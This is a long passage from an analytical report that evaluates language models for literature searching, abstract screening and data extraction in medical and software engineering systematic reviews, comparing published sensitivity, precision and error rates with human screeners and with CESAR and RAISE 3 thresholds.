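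Skilled searchers also get different results. *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies*, published in 2026, compared conventional MEDLINE searches with searches that two other librarians built using PubReMiner, a tool that counts word frequencies. The conventional searches generally did better. But in one review, the conventional search found only 58% of the eligible studies, while one PubReMiner search found 84% and the other 39%.

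Published systematic reviews also miss studies. *Assessment of Duplicate Evidence in Systematic Reviews* found 25 systematic reviews on imaging in children with COVID-19, and 11 eligible studies that none of them included. Timing explained much of this. The most recent of the largest reviews lacked 19 of the 28 eligible studies, but 15 of those came out after its search, and the other four were probably oversights.

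### Repeating a search

Boolean searches can seldom be repeated in practice, although reviewers often defend them as repeatable by anyone. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, tried to rerun 453 database searches from 100 reviews. Only 47 searches (10.4%) returned a number of results within 10% of the original, and one review was fully reproducible.

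Most of the failures came from poor reporting. Rethlefsen and colleagues could compare the old and new counts for only 88 searches, and the counts agreed within 10% for 47 (53%) of them. Software that saves each query automatically, as *ReviewPilot* does, could therefore make Boolean searching more reproducible. The team would rerun the saved query, even if the model wrote a different one the next day.

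Semantic search is harder to repeat because an update to the index or the ranking model can change the results for the same query. Lau and Golder found Elicit's selection of 500 papers less transparent and less reproducible than a database search, and Elicit acknowledges that semantic search has both weaknesses. It is less clear how much the results vary. Nekolaichuk's design should help measure this because it runs every question through Undermind twice.

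### Exploration and formal retrieval

RAISE 3 keeps agents out of formal retrieval. Part of the case for doing so, according to the table that Cochrane reproduces, is that an agent's results depend heavily on the sources it can reach and a person has to guide it at each stage. Adam adds that people should be able to evaluate and reproduce a search, and that a team can measure an automated search only afterwards, against studies the team already knows. The same limit on measurement applies to librarians' searches, but a second librarian can read a Boolean query and notice a missing synonym before anyone runs it, and there is no equivalent check on a ranking.

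These tools can find studies that Boolean searches miss. In Lau and Golder's study, Elicit found 11 eligible papers that the original reviews lacked. Four were fertility trials in neither MEDLINE nor Embase. Another, on physical activity, was in a database that the reviewers had searched, but their filter for economic studies removed it.

Those 11 papers are a good reason to add an AI search, but the 125 that Elicit missed are a stronger reason not to rely on it alone. Elicit now also suggests running keyword searches first and using semantic search as a supplement. Read literally, RAISE 3 forbids even that, which seems too strict, because review teams already ask experts for studies they may have missed, and nobody can repeat that exactly either. If a team runs its Boolean searches first, records the question and date of the AI search, and screens the extra papers by the same criteria, the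 main drawback is some additional reading.

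## Screening titles, abstracts and full texts

Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026) note in *TiAb Review Plugin* that a typical review team screens about 2,900 records, reads the full text of 8% (roughly 230) and includes 1% (roughly 29 studies). Nearly all the work goes into rejecting records, and the main danger is rejecting a study that should be included.

### How often people miss eligible studies

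The estimate that a single screener misses 13% of relevant studies comes from a randomised trial that Gartlehner led in 2020. Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026) give the trial's main figures in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*. Its 280 participants screened 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews. One person found 86.6% of the relevant studies (95% confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%) and correctly rejected 79.2% of the other records. Two people found 97.5% of the relevant studies (95.1% to 98.8%).

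If two screeners' mistakes were independent, the pair would miss 13.4% of 13.4%, or 1.8%, which is close to the observed 2.5%. A second screener helps only by catching records the first one missed, and people seem to do this fairly well.

### How a model screens

The simplest screening prompt contains the review's eligibility criteria, the title and abstract of one record, and an instruction to answer "include" or "exclude", often with a reason. Software sends a separate prompt for each record, so the model classifies each one without access to the others.

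Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model to screen*, used a more structured form. They tested it on a living review (one that its authors keep updating) of drugs that act on dopamine in people with depression. They turned the criteria into eight true-or-false questions for GPT-4o, each describing a reason to exclude a record, such as the absence of human participants. A small slip in a prompt like this can reverse a criterion. An intermediate version, as printed, had the model return TRUE under the label "not_rct" if the study *was* a randomised controlled trial. The final version corrects this.

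Splitting the screening decision into one question per criterion shows which criterion a record failed, but it also creates more chances to wrongly exclude an eligible study. If a model answers each of eight questions correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, an eligible record passes all eight only about 85% of the time.

Abstracts often leave out information needed to check a study against the review's criteria. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) told their models to assume that the full text might meet a criterion the abstract didn't address, and to exclude a record only if the abstract explicitly contradicted a criterion. For full texts, they told the models to exclude a study if information was missing or unclear. The first rule is sensible, but the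 second could exclude a trial for poor reporting, which Cochrane forbids if the trial measured the right outcome.

A model can rate each record instead of answering yes or no, and the review team then chooses a cut-off. Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025), in *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, asked three small models for ratings from 0 to 100 and compared cut-offs of 25, 50 and 75. A higher cut-off usually saves more work but misses more eligible studies. But on a review about antibiotic-resistant bacteria, Llama 3.1 8B had 99.7% sensitivity and about 13% specificity at all three cut-offs, because it rated most records above 75. A team can't treat these ratings as probabilities without checking them against known screening decisions.

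### Tests on medical reviews

Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, ran one of the largest tests. They took all 23 reviews from a 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library, repeated the searches and kept 119,695 records that had abstracts. They first tried six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with six prompts each on a subset of 800 records, which three researchers also screened.

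On the subset, the best combination of model and prompt found every eligible record, while the best researcher found 77.5%. The test on the full set used five of the models, each with one chosen prompt. Their sensitivity ranged from 75.6% to 100%, but the highest precision was 9.6%, down from 92.7% on the subset.

Precision fell mostly because eligible records were much rarer in the full set. The subset contained 271 eligible records and 529 rejected ones, 23 from each review, so about one in three was eligible. In the full set, the same 271 were about one in 440. The full run was also not a fresh test of sensitivity, because Sanghera and colleagues had chosen the prompts by their performance on the subset, which already contained every eligible record.

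The comparison with the researchers also slightly favoured the models. Each model's result came from the best of several prompts, whereas the three people, who were not experts in the topics, had only the published criteria. Even so, their results suggest that people who screen from written criteria alone may do much worse than the team that wrote the criteria.

Homiar and colleagues developed their prompt on 1,045 records between July and September 2024, then tested GPT-4o on the remaining 11,939 and on two later updates. GPT-4o rejected none of the studies that the review ultimately included. Its sensitivity, measured against the records that human screeners had passed at the title and abstract stage, was 91% in the main set, 100% in the first update and 58% in the second.

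The 58% comes from an update in which GPT-4o rejected five of the 12 records that the human screeners had passed. The reviewers rejected the same five after reading the full texts, so none of these rejections lost a study that belonged in the review. The 100% for finally included studies is limited evidence, because the two updates contained only three such studies. The main set contained at most 60, and even a perfect score on 60 has a confidence interval that starts at 94%.

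Prompt development took an estimated 30 to 40 hours. In the two updates, GPT-4o would have saved the team from screening 418 records, which would take 14 to 35 hours at the 2 to 5 minutes per record that Homiar and colleagues assume. The time saved would therefore exceed the development time only after further updates, or in a review that used the prompt from the start. The results were at least stable. When Homiar and colleagues ran 73 included records through the prompt ten times each, GPT-4o wrongly excluded a record once in 730 decisions.

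Other tests on held-out records gave similar results. Looareesuwan and colleagues developed prompts on five example records from each of five reviews and tested them on the remaining records between October 2024 and January 2026. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies in every review, but Qwen 2.5 found only 77% to 89%. Kataoka and colleagues tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on five public datasets, where it found 94% to 100% of the eligible records. Its precision was only 2% to 15%, but people could still have skipped 49% to 88% of the records.

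### How far the wording moves the result

Adam and colleagues wrote 515 prompts and ran each on titles and on abstracts. They used three open models from 2024 (two sizes of Llama 3, and Mistral Large) and four medical reviews published after the models' training ended. Average sensitivity ranged from 35.6% to 98.8%, depending on the prompt.

The prompt with the highest sensitivity consisted only of "You are a world-class clinical researcher" and the required answer format, with no criteria or instruction to screen. Its specificity was 8.7%, so the models included almost everything. Adding the review's criteria lowered sensitivity by nearly five percentage points on average but improved the balance between sensitivity and precision. With the best-balanced prompt, the models found only 72.2% of the eligible studies. That prompt told them to include a record only if it *definitively* met the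 criteria. Looareesuwan and colleagues used an instruction that a hurried reviewer could mistake for this one, telling their models to exclude a record only if it clearly failed the criteria.

A claim that a model "matches humans" on sensitivity also needs a specificity figure. On abstracts, the 515 prompts averaged 86.6% sensitivity, the same as a single person in the 2020 trial, but their average specificity was 30.9%, compared with 79.2% for the person. Across six reviews in *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* (Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B also matched the single-screener sensitivity on average but fell short on specificity. Naïve Bayes, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, had higher sensitivity than the single screener and also fell short on specificity, though it had first learned from 70% of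 each review's records.

### Votes and human checks

A team can combine the screening decisions of several models, or of a model and a person. If one vote to include is enough to keep a record, the team misses fewer relevant studies but keeps more irrelevant ones. Requiring every screener to vote to include has the opposite effect, and a majority vote falls in between.

Sciurti and colleagues screened records by a majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Across three reviews, the vote kept all 80 studies that were finally included, even at the cut-off of 75, and rejected 86% to 96% of the other records. This is impressive for such small models, two of which ran on a desktop computer. GPT-4o mini, the only paid model, cost less than $2 per review.

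Other claims for voting are weaker. In the final version of their paper, from May 2025, Sanghera and colleagues report 66 combinations that found every eligible record in the 800-record subset. Each was a pair that kept a record if either member included it. The 11 most precise pairs all contained GPT-3.5 with a prompt that strongly favoured inclusion, which had already found every eligible record alone. The second member of each of these pairs could therefore add only ineligible records, which could not improve precision.

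Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) point out in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* that voting works best when models make different mistakes, but that models share much of their training data. They measured agreement among nine models and found it was high (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), which could mean that the models are reliable or that they make the same errors.

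*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) provides some evidence for the less welcome explanation. Hilkenmeier and colleagues accept a decision only when three models agree and leave the other records to a person. On six datasets, tested with models from 2024 or earlier, the models agreed on 57% to 85% of the records. Hilkenmeier and colleagues report better scores for this method than for majority voting, but the comparison is unfair. They scored majority voting on all the records and unanimity only on those where the models agreed, which are probably easier. In one dataset, the three models unanimously rejected 15% of the eligible records on which they agreed, and under this method no person would see those records again.

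*Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of Cochrane's group for rapid reviews, which save time by relaxing some steps. The group rejects full automation of any step, but suggests that a model could re-examine the abstracts that a lone screener has excluded. This is safer than letting the model exclude studies, because it can recover studies the screener missed but can't remove any the screener kept.

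### Whether newer models screen better

Most of these tests used models that are now several generations old. In a paper from October 2026, Huotala and colleagues tested whether newer models do better. They compared eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with seven older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their benchmark consists of 34,528 records from 24 software engineering reviews, but they ran most of the newer models on a sample of 1,726 to limit the cost.

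The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no better than chance. It rose from 0.347 for the older models to 0.365 for the newer ones when averaged across reviews, but fell from 0.433 to 0.412 when all records were pooled. The older models missed 49% of eligible papers, and the newer ones missed 59%.

The newer models seem to have become stricter rather than generally worse. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pooled coefficient, 0.46, and 75% of the papers it included were eligible, but it missed 62% of the eligible papers. GPT-4o had a coefficient of 0.44, and 51% of the papers it included were eligible, but it missed only 36% of the eligible papers. The coefficient gives missed studies and wrong inclusions equal weight, so it can rise while a model becomes less suitable for screening.

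Kataoka and colleagues saw a similar shift. After choosing their settings for Gemini 3.0 Flash, they tested nine more models on the dataset they had used for tuning. None exceeded Gemini's 96.1% sensitivity, and the most recent models tended to have lower sensitivity but higher precision. The comparison favours Gemini because the other models ran with settings chosen for it.

Language models may still be improving at screening. Six of Huotala and colleagues' eight newer models ran at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model works through a problem before answering. The other two, Qwen 3.6 Plus at medium effort and DeepSeek V4 Pro at high effort, missed the fewest eligible papers. Two models are weak evidence that more reasoning helps, and an earlier study by the same researchers found that it made a negligible difference. The researchers also reused a prompt from that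 study, and different wording might reduce some of the strictness, given how much the older models' results varied across the 515 prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since.

Prompts still matter for more recent models. In a 2026 test described by Huotala and colleagues, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, prompt optimisation raised recall by 3.7% to 37.1%. The test used 100 papers chosen because models disagreed about them, so the gain on ordinary records would probably be smaller.

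### Why software engineering scores are so low

Even the older models missed about half of the eligible papers in this benchmark, while similar models missed few or none in medicine. The share of eligible papers missed depended more on the review than on the model. On the full benchmark, it ranged from 18% in one review to 85% in another.

Vague or unusable criteria are part of the reason. Some depend on the year or place of publication, which abstracts seldom mention. Huotala and colleagues rewrote the criteria for seven difficult reviews, splitting compound rules and removing those that nobody could check from an abstract. Recall improved only slightly, which suggests that much of what guided the original reviewers was never in the written criteria. In one review, the nine models' decisions agreed with the team's less often than chance would predict. Because the disagreement was so consistent,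 the written criteria probably don't describe how the team chose.

The benchmark is also unusual in that two of its reviews contain no excluded records, so a model can lose points on them only by rejecting something. People may find this material hard too. In the group's 2024 study, GPT-4 found 42% of the eligible software engineering papers and performed about as well as Master's students.

### Full texts

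Results for full-text screening are not clearly better than those for abstracts, although the task ought to be easier because the paper usually contains what the abstract left out. In Looareesuwan and colleagues' five reviews, Llama 3.1 found 93% to 100% of the eligible studies from full texts, Gemini 2.0 Flash 83% to 100%, and Qwen 2.5 67% to 90%. Before this test, the researchers put back the eligible studies that each model had missed at the abstract stage, so the scores measure full-text screening alone. A team that used a model for both stages would miss more eligible studies.

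Kataoka and colleagues summarise several other tests. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a pooled sensitivity of 87% across six meta-analyses in thoracic surgery. ChatGPT 5.0 also reached 87%, with 70% specificity, on 170 articles from one review. Review Copilot, a tool built on GPT-4, found 97.6% of the eligible studies in four reviews, but its specificity fell from 83.6% on abstracts to 47.4% on full texts. Some fall is expected, because the clearly ineligible papers have already been removed and those that remain are harder to rule out. But the full-text figure is below 50%, the level at which CESAR would drop a full-text tool.

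A model also can't read a paper the team doesn't have. Looareesuwan and colleagues left out records whose full text was missing or inaccessible, including 115 of 485 in one review. In a real review, someone would have to obtain and read any of those that looked eligible.

### Whether a model can beat its reference standard

All these tests treat human decisions as correct, so the original reviewers score 100% by definition. If a model finds an eligible study they overlooked, that counts as a false positive. These tests therefore seem unable to show that a model is better than people unless somebody re-judges the disagreements.

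A model cannot outscore the people whose decisions set the standard, but a test can also compare it with other people, as Sanghera and colleagues did. If two experts have screened the records and read the full texts, their decisions can serve as the standard for both a model and a separate single screener, and either can score higher. The standard will contain some errors, but they need not favour the model or the screener.

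To compare a model with the original team, assessors only need to re-judge the records on which the two disagree. Records on which they agree can't change which of them found more eligible studies, because both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a team includes 40 studies, all of them eligible, and a model includes 38 of these plus 500 other records. The usual method, which treats the team's decisions as correct, gives the model a sensitivity of 95%. If independent assessors find that 5 of the 500 are eligible, the model has found 43 eligible studies and the team 40. The true sensitivity of each is still unknown, because both may have missed the same studies.

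The assessors should not know whether a человек or the model included a record, and they need to examine disagreements in both directions. Using final inclusions as the standard checks only the records that the human screeners kept and the model rejected. In Homiar and colleagues' second update, full-text reading showed that five records GPT-4o seemed to have missed were ineligible, but the reviewers did not read the full texts of records that GPT-4o had kept and the human screeners had rejected. Lau and Golder checked the other direction in their search study by asking the original reviewers about the extra papers Elicit found. Screening studies could do the same, although a model with low precision would leave the assessors a lot to read.

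### Scores against the 80% and 95% limits

The table sets the main title and abstract results beside the human figures, for comparison with CESAR's 80% minimum and 95% target.

| Screener | Material | Sensitivity | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person, 2020 | Two reviews | 86.6% | Adam and colleagues |
| Two people, 2020 | The same two reviews | 97.5% | Adam and colleagues |
| Five models, 2024 | 23 Cochrane reviews | 75.6% to 100% | Sanghera and colleagues |
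| GPT-4o, 2024 | One living review | 100% of final inclusions; 58% to 100% of records passed at the abstract stage | Homiar and colleagues |
| Majority vote of three small models from 2024, cut-off 50 | Three reviews | 100% of final inclusions; over 90% of records passed at the abstract stage | Sciurti and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2024 to 2026 | Five reviews | 90% to 100% | Looareesuwan and colleagues |
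| Gemini 3.0 Flash, 2026 | Five public datasets | 94% to 100% | Kataoka and colleagues |
| Eight newer models, 2026 | Sample from 24 software engineering reviews | 33% to 48% | Huotala and colleagues |

The best results reach the 95% target, but typical results are lower. Kataoka and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 15 screening models with a pooled sensitivity of 81% and an interval from 62% to 92%. The pooled estimate is just above the minimum, but the entire interval is below the target.

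Scores vary so much between reviews that a team would want to test a model on its own records, and RAISE 3 requires this. Such a test is difficult for screening because so few records are eligible. Hilkenmeier and colleagues advise screening 10% to 20% of the records by hand first and checking the model against those decisions. In a review with 2,900 records and 29 eligible studies, that sample would contain about three to six eligible studies, too few to distinguish 80% sensitivity from 95%. Even if the team screened every record by hand and the model found all 29 studies, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 88%. The team could instead test the model on the records that people pass at the abstract stage, which are about eight times as common as eligible studies, but most of those records are ineligible. A model that only rechecks one person's exclusions needs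 much less evidence, because at worst it wastes some of the team's time.

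## Extracting data from the included studies

A study that passes screening can still enter the review with the wrong numbers. Reviewers use the extraction form to record simple facts, such as the year of publication, and to describe the participants, the dose or the length of follow-up. The entries used in a meta-analysis are mostly numbers. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as death, reviewers need the number of events and the number of people in each group. For a measurement such as blood pressure, they need each group's mean, standard deviation and size. Some trials report only an effect size, such as a relative risk. Reviewers may also record a study's limitations, which can be worded correctly in more than one way.

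Many errors start with tables. One table may give results at three time points, for two doses, and both for everyone randomised and for only those who finished treatment. The extractor has to pick the cell that matches the protocol. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (2025) reports that ISLaR 2.0, a review platform built on GPT-4 Turbo, had particular trouble with tables when tested. Other results appear only in a figure, so the extractor has to read them off the axis. A trial may also have several reports, such as a main paper, a two-year follow-up and a register entry. An extractor who mixes them up could divide the number of deaths in one by the number of patients in another.

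Some values have to be calculated. Cochrane training slides include a model's explanation of how it calculated the number of women in each group, which was not in the table. It subtracted the number of men from the total, which is a sound method.

Confusing a standard error with a standard deviation does more damage. The standard deviation measures how much people vary, and the standard error measures how uncertain the mean is:

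standard error = standard deviation / √n

With 100 people in each group, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error. If a reviewer enters the standard error as the standard deviation, the software treats the trial as ten times as precise as it is and gives it 100 times its proper weight. In a meta-analysis of ten equally precise trials, that trial's share of the weight would rise from 10% to about 92%.

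### How often people make mistakes

Tahmasebi and colleagues put the human error rate at around 15% of extracted items and describe most errors as minor, such as rounding mistakes. They cite Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper's 2017 review of six methodological studies, *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, but the review gives no overall rate. Its closest figure comes from a 2010 experiment in which 12% to 16% of items were inaccurate and another 10% to 14% were missing, for a total of 24% to 28%, depending on how the researchers grouped the extractors by experience. If the 15% came from this experiment, it leaves out missing items.

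Experienced extractors in that experiment were generally faster than beginners but made about as many errors. The other studies that Mathes and colleagues collected counted errors differently, which is one reason the rates vary so much.

| Material | Errors | Effect on pooled results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three reviews of the same eight trials (2013) | 8% to 42%, depending on the outcome and review | Relative risks moved by 0.01 to 0.05 |
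| 27 meta-analyses, two trials checked in each (2007) | At least one wrong trial in 63% of meta-analyses | Wrong in 70% of the 10 faulty meta-analyses that the researchers recalculated |
| Reviews from one Cochrane group (2005) | Half of the reviews had errors | Every error changed a summary result, but none changed a conclusion |
| The 2010 experiment | 24% to 28% of items | No significant differences between experience levels across five outcomes |

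In the 2007 study, "wrong" meant off by more than 0.1 standard deviations, half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. So extraction errors often change the pooled effect, but there is little evidence that they often overturn a conclusion. The samples are small, though, and there are exceptions. When several people extracted data from the same trials for ten meta-analyses, the pooled effects in one of them differed by at least a full standard deviation.

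Even a paper about extraction errors can contain inconsistencies of this kind. One member of Mathes's team extracted the data and another checked them, but their paper gives the number of reviews in the 2005 study as 42 in the text and 34 in a table. It also attaches the same p-value, 0.308, to inaccurate values in one place and to missing values in another.

### Wrong, missing and invented values

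An extractor can fail in three ways that need different checks. A wrong value differs from the one in the paper, often because it belongs to another group, time point or set of patients. Comparing the form with the paper will catch it. A missing value is in the paper but not on the form. On the form, it looks the same as a result the trial never reported, so the checker has to search the paper again. An invented value has no basis in the paper. Asking for the supporting passage helps expose it, provided somebody confirms the passage is real.

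A missing outcome can matter as much as a missing study, because the trial then drops out of that calculation.

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, sorted models' errors in this way. They ran the tests in May and June 2024 and published the paper in April 2026. ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each extracted data from 36 studies of sepsis treatment. For background information, such as study design and participants, between 82% (ChatGPT-4o) and 92% (Claude) of entries had no errors. For outcomes, the range was 28% (Gemini) to 81% (Claude).

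Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A background entry counted as error-free if roughly 80% of its content was right, but an outcome number had to be exact.

Most of the outcome errors were omissions. In the first session, with the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o made 77 errors in 208 outcome entries, and 62 of those errors were missing values. Claude made 31 errors, of which 26 were missing values. ChatGPT-4o and Claude each invented only two outcome values. Gemini invented one outcome value but 11 of the 504 background entries.

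Oami and colleagues tried two other prompts, one telling the models to think step by step and one telling them to review and improve their own answers, but most scores changed by only a few points. The exception was Gemini, whose error-free rate on outcomes rose from 28% to 63% when it reviewed its own work. They also repeated the extraction across three sessions, and the outcome data matched only 45% (ChatGPT-4o) to 66% (Claude) of the time. They used the public web versions without controlling the model version, so updates may explain some of the differences between sessions.

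Li and colleagues also found high precision but poor recall in the study that led to their three-tier proposal. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini all tended to leave out key information from trials in hypertension, diabetes and orthopaedics. Prompts customised to the task raised recall by up to 15%.

However, an open-source system built on OpenAI's models produced more wrong values than missing ones. Its developers used 290 trials of talking therapy for insomnia to write and refine the prompts, then tested the system on five trials from a later search. Its accuracy on these was 62% with GPT-4o and 75% with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Of the values it should have found, the o3 version got 74.9% right and about 19% wrong, and it missed 6.5%. It was more accurate on text (82%) than on numbers (74%). Five trials are very few, and some reference values in the project came from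 the trials' authors rather than the papers, so no model could have found them.

The proportion of blanks in a test set can also change which method looks best. Slides from the EPPI Centre, a University College London group that develops review methods, describe a pilot in which Claude 2 extracted 160 items from ten psoriasis trials and got 154 (96.3%) right. It missed four values, rounded one wrongly and made one serious error, in which it gave data for the wrong dose and invented some of the figures. It also exposed 21 minor human errors, apparently including a standard deviation of 11.1 typed as 1.1.

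The open-source system matched that 96.3% on the same trials when GPT-4o extracted four items at a time, compared with 84.4% when it extracted everything at once. On the insomnia trials, however, the four-item method lowered accuracy from 72% to 55%. GPT-4o filled in nearly everything, correctly leaving only 3% of the unneeded entries blank. Some of what it added may have been real data that the reviewers didn't want. In the psoriasis trials, only three of the 160 items were absent, so filling in blanks barely affected accuracy.

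A more recent case study found a more even mix of errors. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, used Nested Knowledge's Smart Tags feature to repeat a review of the economic burden of pancreatic cancer. On average, 73% of the items were correct, 13% wrong, 8% missing and 5% incomplete. They found no invented values. Costs had the most wrong values (25%), but basic study characteristics had the lowest accuracy (63%), so descriptive fields are not always easy to extract. Nested Knowledge is one of the two tools in CESAR, although the company has reworked Smart Tags since this test.

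### SciLitBench

Most of these tests cover a few dozen papers or fewer. *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) used an entire review to test 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The review covered the use of computers to automate literature reviews. A search of PubMed, Semantic Scholar and Scopus returned 42,981 records, of which 1,819 passed abstract screening. The researchers obtained the full text of 1,012 and included 888 in the final set.

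For each paper, they recorded the publication year, subject area, review step it automated, computational approach, evaluation results and limitations. This produced 16,777 entries. The table gives the best score in each field, so no single model achieved all of these scores.

| Field | Measure | Best score | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication year | Accuracy | 0.97 | gpt-oss 20B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B |
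| Subject area | Overlap | 0.70 | Qwen3 30B |
| Review step automated | Overlap | 0.61 | gpt-oss 20B |
| Computational approach | Overlap | 0.37 | gpt-oss 20B |
| Evaluation results | Recall | 0.30 | Qwen3 32B |
| Limitations | Recall | 0.25 | Llama 3.3 70B |

Overlap here is the number of labels that the model and the reference share, divided by the number of distinct labels across both. It is a strict measure. If the reference lists two approaches and the model lists one of them plus a wrong one, the overlap is only 0.33.

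Evaluation results and limitations have no fixed labels, so Zabaleta and Lin used an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) to compare each item with the reference. They adjusted the judge's scores for the errors it made on 100 papers with known answers.

No model combined high recall with high precision. Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most limitations, but only 17% of those it listed were correct. The older Llama 3 70B extracted evaluation results with 92% precision but recovered only about 1% of them. A reviewer who checked only the results it extracted would find few errors. Limitations missing from the extraction form are also unlikely to appear in the written summary, where a model may omit still more.

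In a further test, Llama 3.3 70B worked through the stages in sequence on 1,000 papers. It kept 97.6% of the relevant records at the abstract stage, and 33 papers reached extraction. The model extracted every field correctly for only four of them. Its accuracy on individual fields could be much higher than this suggests, because a single mistake fails the whole paper. A model that got each of six fields right 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all six right in 12% of papers, about the same as four in 33.

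At the full-text screening stage, Llama 3.3 70B kept every eligible paper with 91% precision. This is only slightly better than keeping all 200 papers, which would have given 86% precision because the researchers had labelled 172 of them by hand as eligible.

Some differences between models may also come from hardware. Zabaleta and Lin limited the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss to 24,000 tokens of input so it would fit on their equipment. The model got the publication year right in 80% of papers, compared with 97% for the 20-billion-parameter version.

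The main gap in SciLitBench is its coverage of proprietary models. Zabaleta and Lin focused on open-weight models because other researchers can preserve and rerun them, whereas a company can change a hosted model without notice. They describe running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on the four simpler fields, but their results tables contain only open-weight models. They didn't include evaluation results or limitations in that run, so SciLitBench can't show whether stronger models would recover more of them.

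The labels are a bigger concern for limitations than for publication years. Zabaleta and Lin relabelled some of the screening decisions after 8 to 12 weeks and found almost perfect agreement. That shows they were consistent, but not that an independent person would have made the same decisions, and they didn't repeat the check for the extracted data. One careful person could divide a paragraph into two limitations and another could divide it into five. A second person might recover far more than 25% of the reference items, but without a human score it is hard to say how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

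### A model with a human checker

Review teams are more likely to have a person check a model's extraction than to use it unread. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested this arrangement in six reviews while they were under way. They compared extraction by Claude, verified by a person, with extraction done entirely by people. The study used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. Assessors who didn't know which method had produced the data judged 9,341 items from 63 studies.

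| | Claude with a human check | People only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Precision | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The Claude arm also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although time was hard to track consistently. This comparison is the best evidence for using a model for extraction, because it took place under working conditions and the same assessors judged both arms. It supports replacing only one of the two people involved in extraction.

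The differences are small, and the confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 9,341 items from only 63 papers as independent. The preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that a model can improve accuracy, but the published version says only that the method may offer a viable and more efficient alternative.

In both arms, precision was high, sensitivity was much lower, and missed items were the most common error. In the Claude arm, about one item in ten was still missing after a person had verified the data. The person seems to have been better at confirming what was on the form than at noticing what was missing. A team that adopts this method should probably have its checker search the paper for every blank outcome, although this will use up some of the time saved.

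### Scores against the 97% and 2% limits

CESAR's limits, 97% for sensitivity and 2% for major errors, apply to the favourable end of each confidence interval. The Claude arm in Gartlehner and colleagues' study would still fail both, because the upper end of its interval for sensitivity was 90.1% and the lower end of its interval for major errors was 2.2%.

The human arm would also fail both thresholds, with a sensitivity of 87.3% and a major error rate of 2.4%. CESAR may therefore drop a tool that performs better than the people it would replace. Gartlehner's April slides give a looser limit of 2.5% for major errors, which both arms would meet, but both would still fail on sensitivity.

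Most other studies are harder to compare with these limits, partly because "sensitivity" has more than one meaning in extraction. Suppose a paper contains 100 values, and a model gets 80 right and 15 wrong and leaves 5 blank. The developers of the open-source system would divide the 80 correct values by all 100, for a sensitivity of 80%. The ISLaR test would exclude the 15 wrong values and divide 80 by the remaining 85, for a sensitivity of 94%.

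ISLaR's 98% sensitivity therefore doesn't show that it meets the target. Given its precision of 86%, its sensitivity by the stricter definition could be from about 85% to 98%, depending on how many of its errors were wrong values rather than entries that should have been blank.

| Method | Reported result | 97% sensitivity | 2% major errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People only, six reviews (Gartlehner and colleagues) | Sensitivity 86.5%, major errors 2.7% | Misses | Misses |
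| Claude 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet with a human check (the same six reviews) | Sensitivity 89.4%, major errors 2.5% | Misses | Misses |
| Open-source system with o3 (released in 2025), five trials | Sensitivity 74.9% | Misses | Severity not graded |
| ISLaR 2.0 with GPT-4 Turbo (2024 version), 21 studies | Sensitivity 98%, ignoring wrong values | Unclear | Severity not graded |
| Three models from 2024, outcome data (Oami and colleagues) | 28% to 81% without error | No exact conversion, but probably misses | Defines major errors differently |
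| Nested Knowledge Smart Tags, published 2026 (Wang-Silvanto and colleagues) | 73% correct | No exact conversion | Severity not graded |
| Best open-weight models, 2026 (Zabaleta and Lin) | 30% of evaluation results, 25% of limitations | Measures free-text items, not trial data | Severity not graded |

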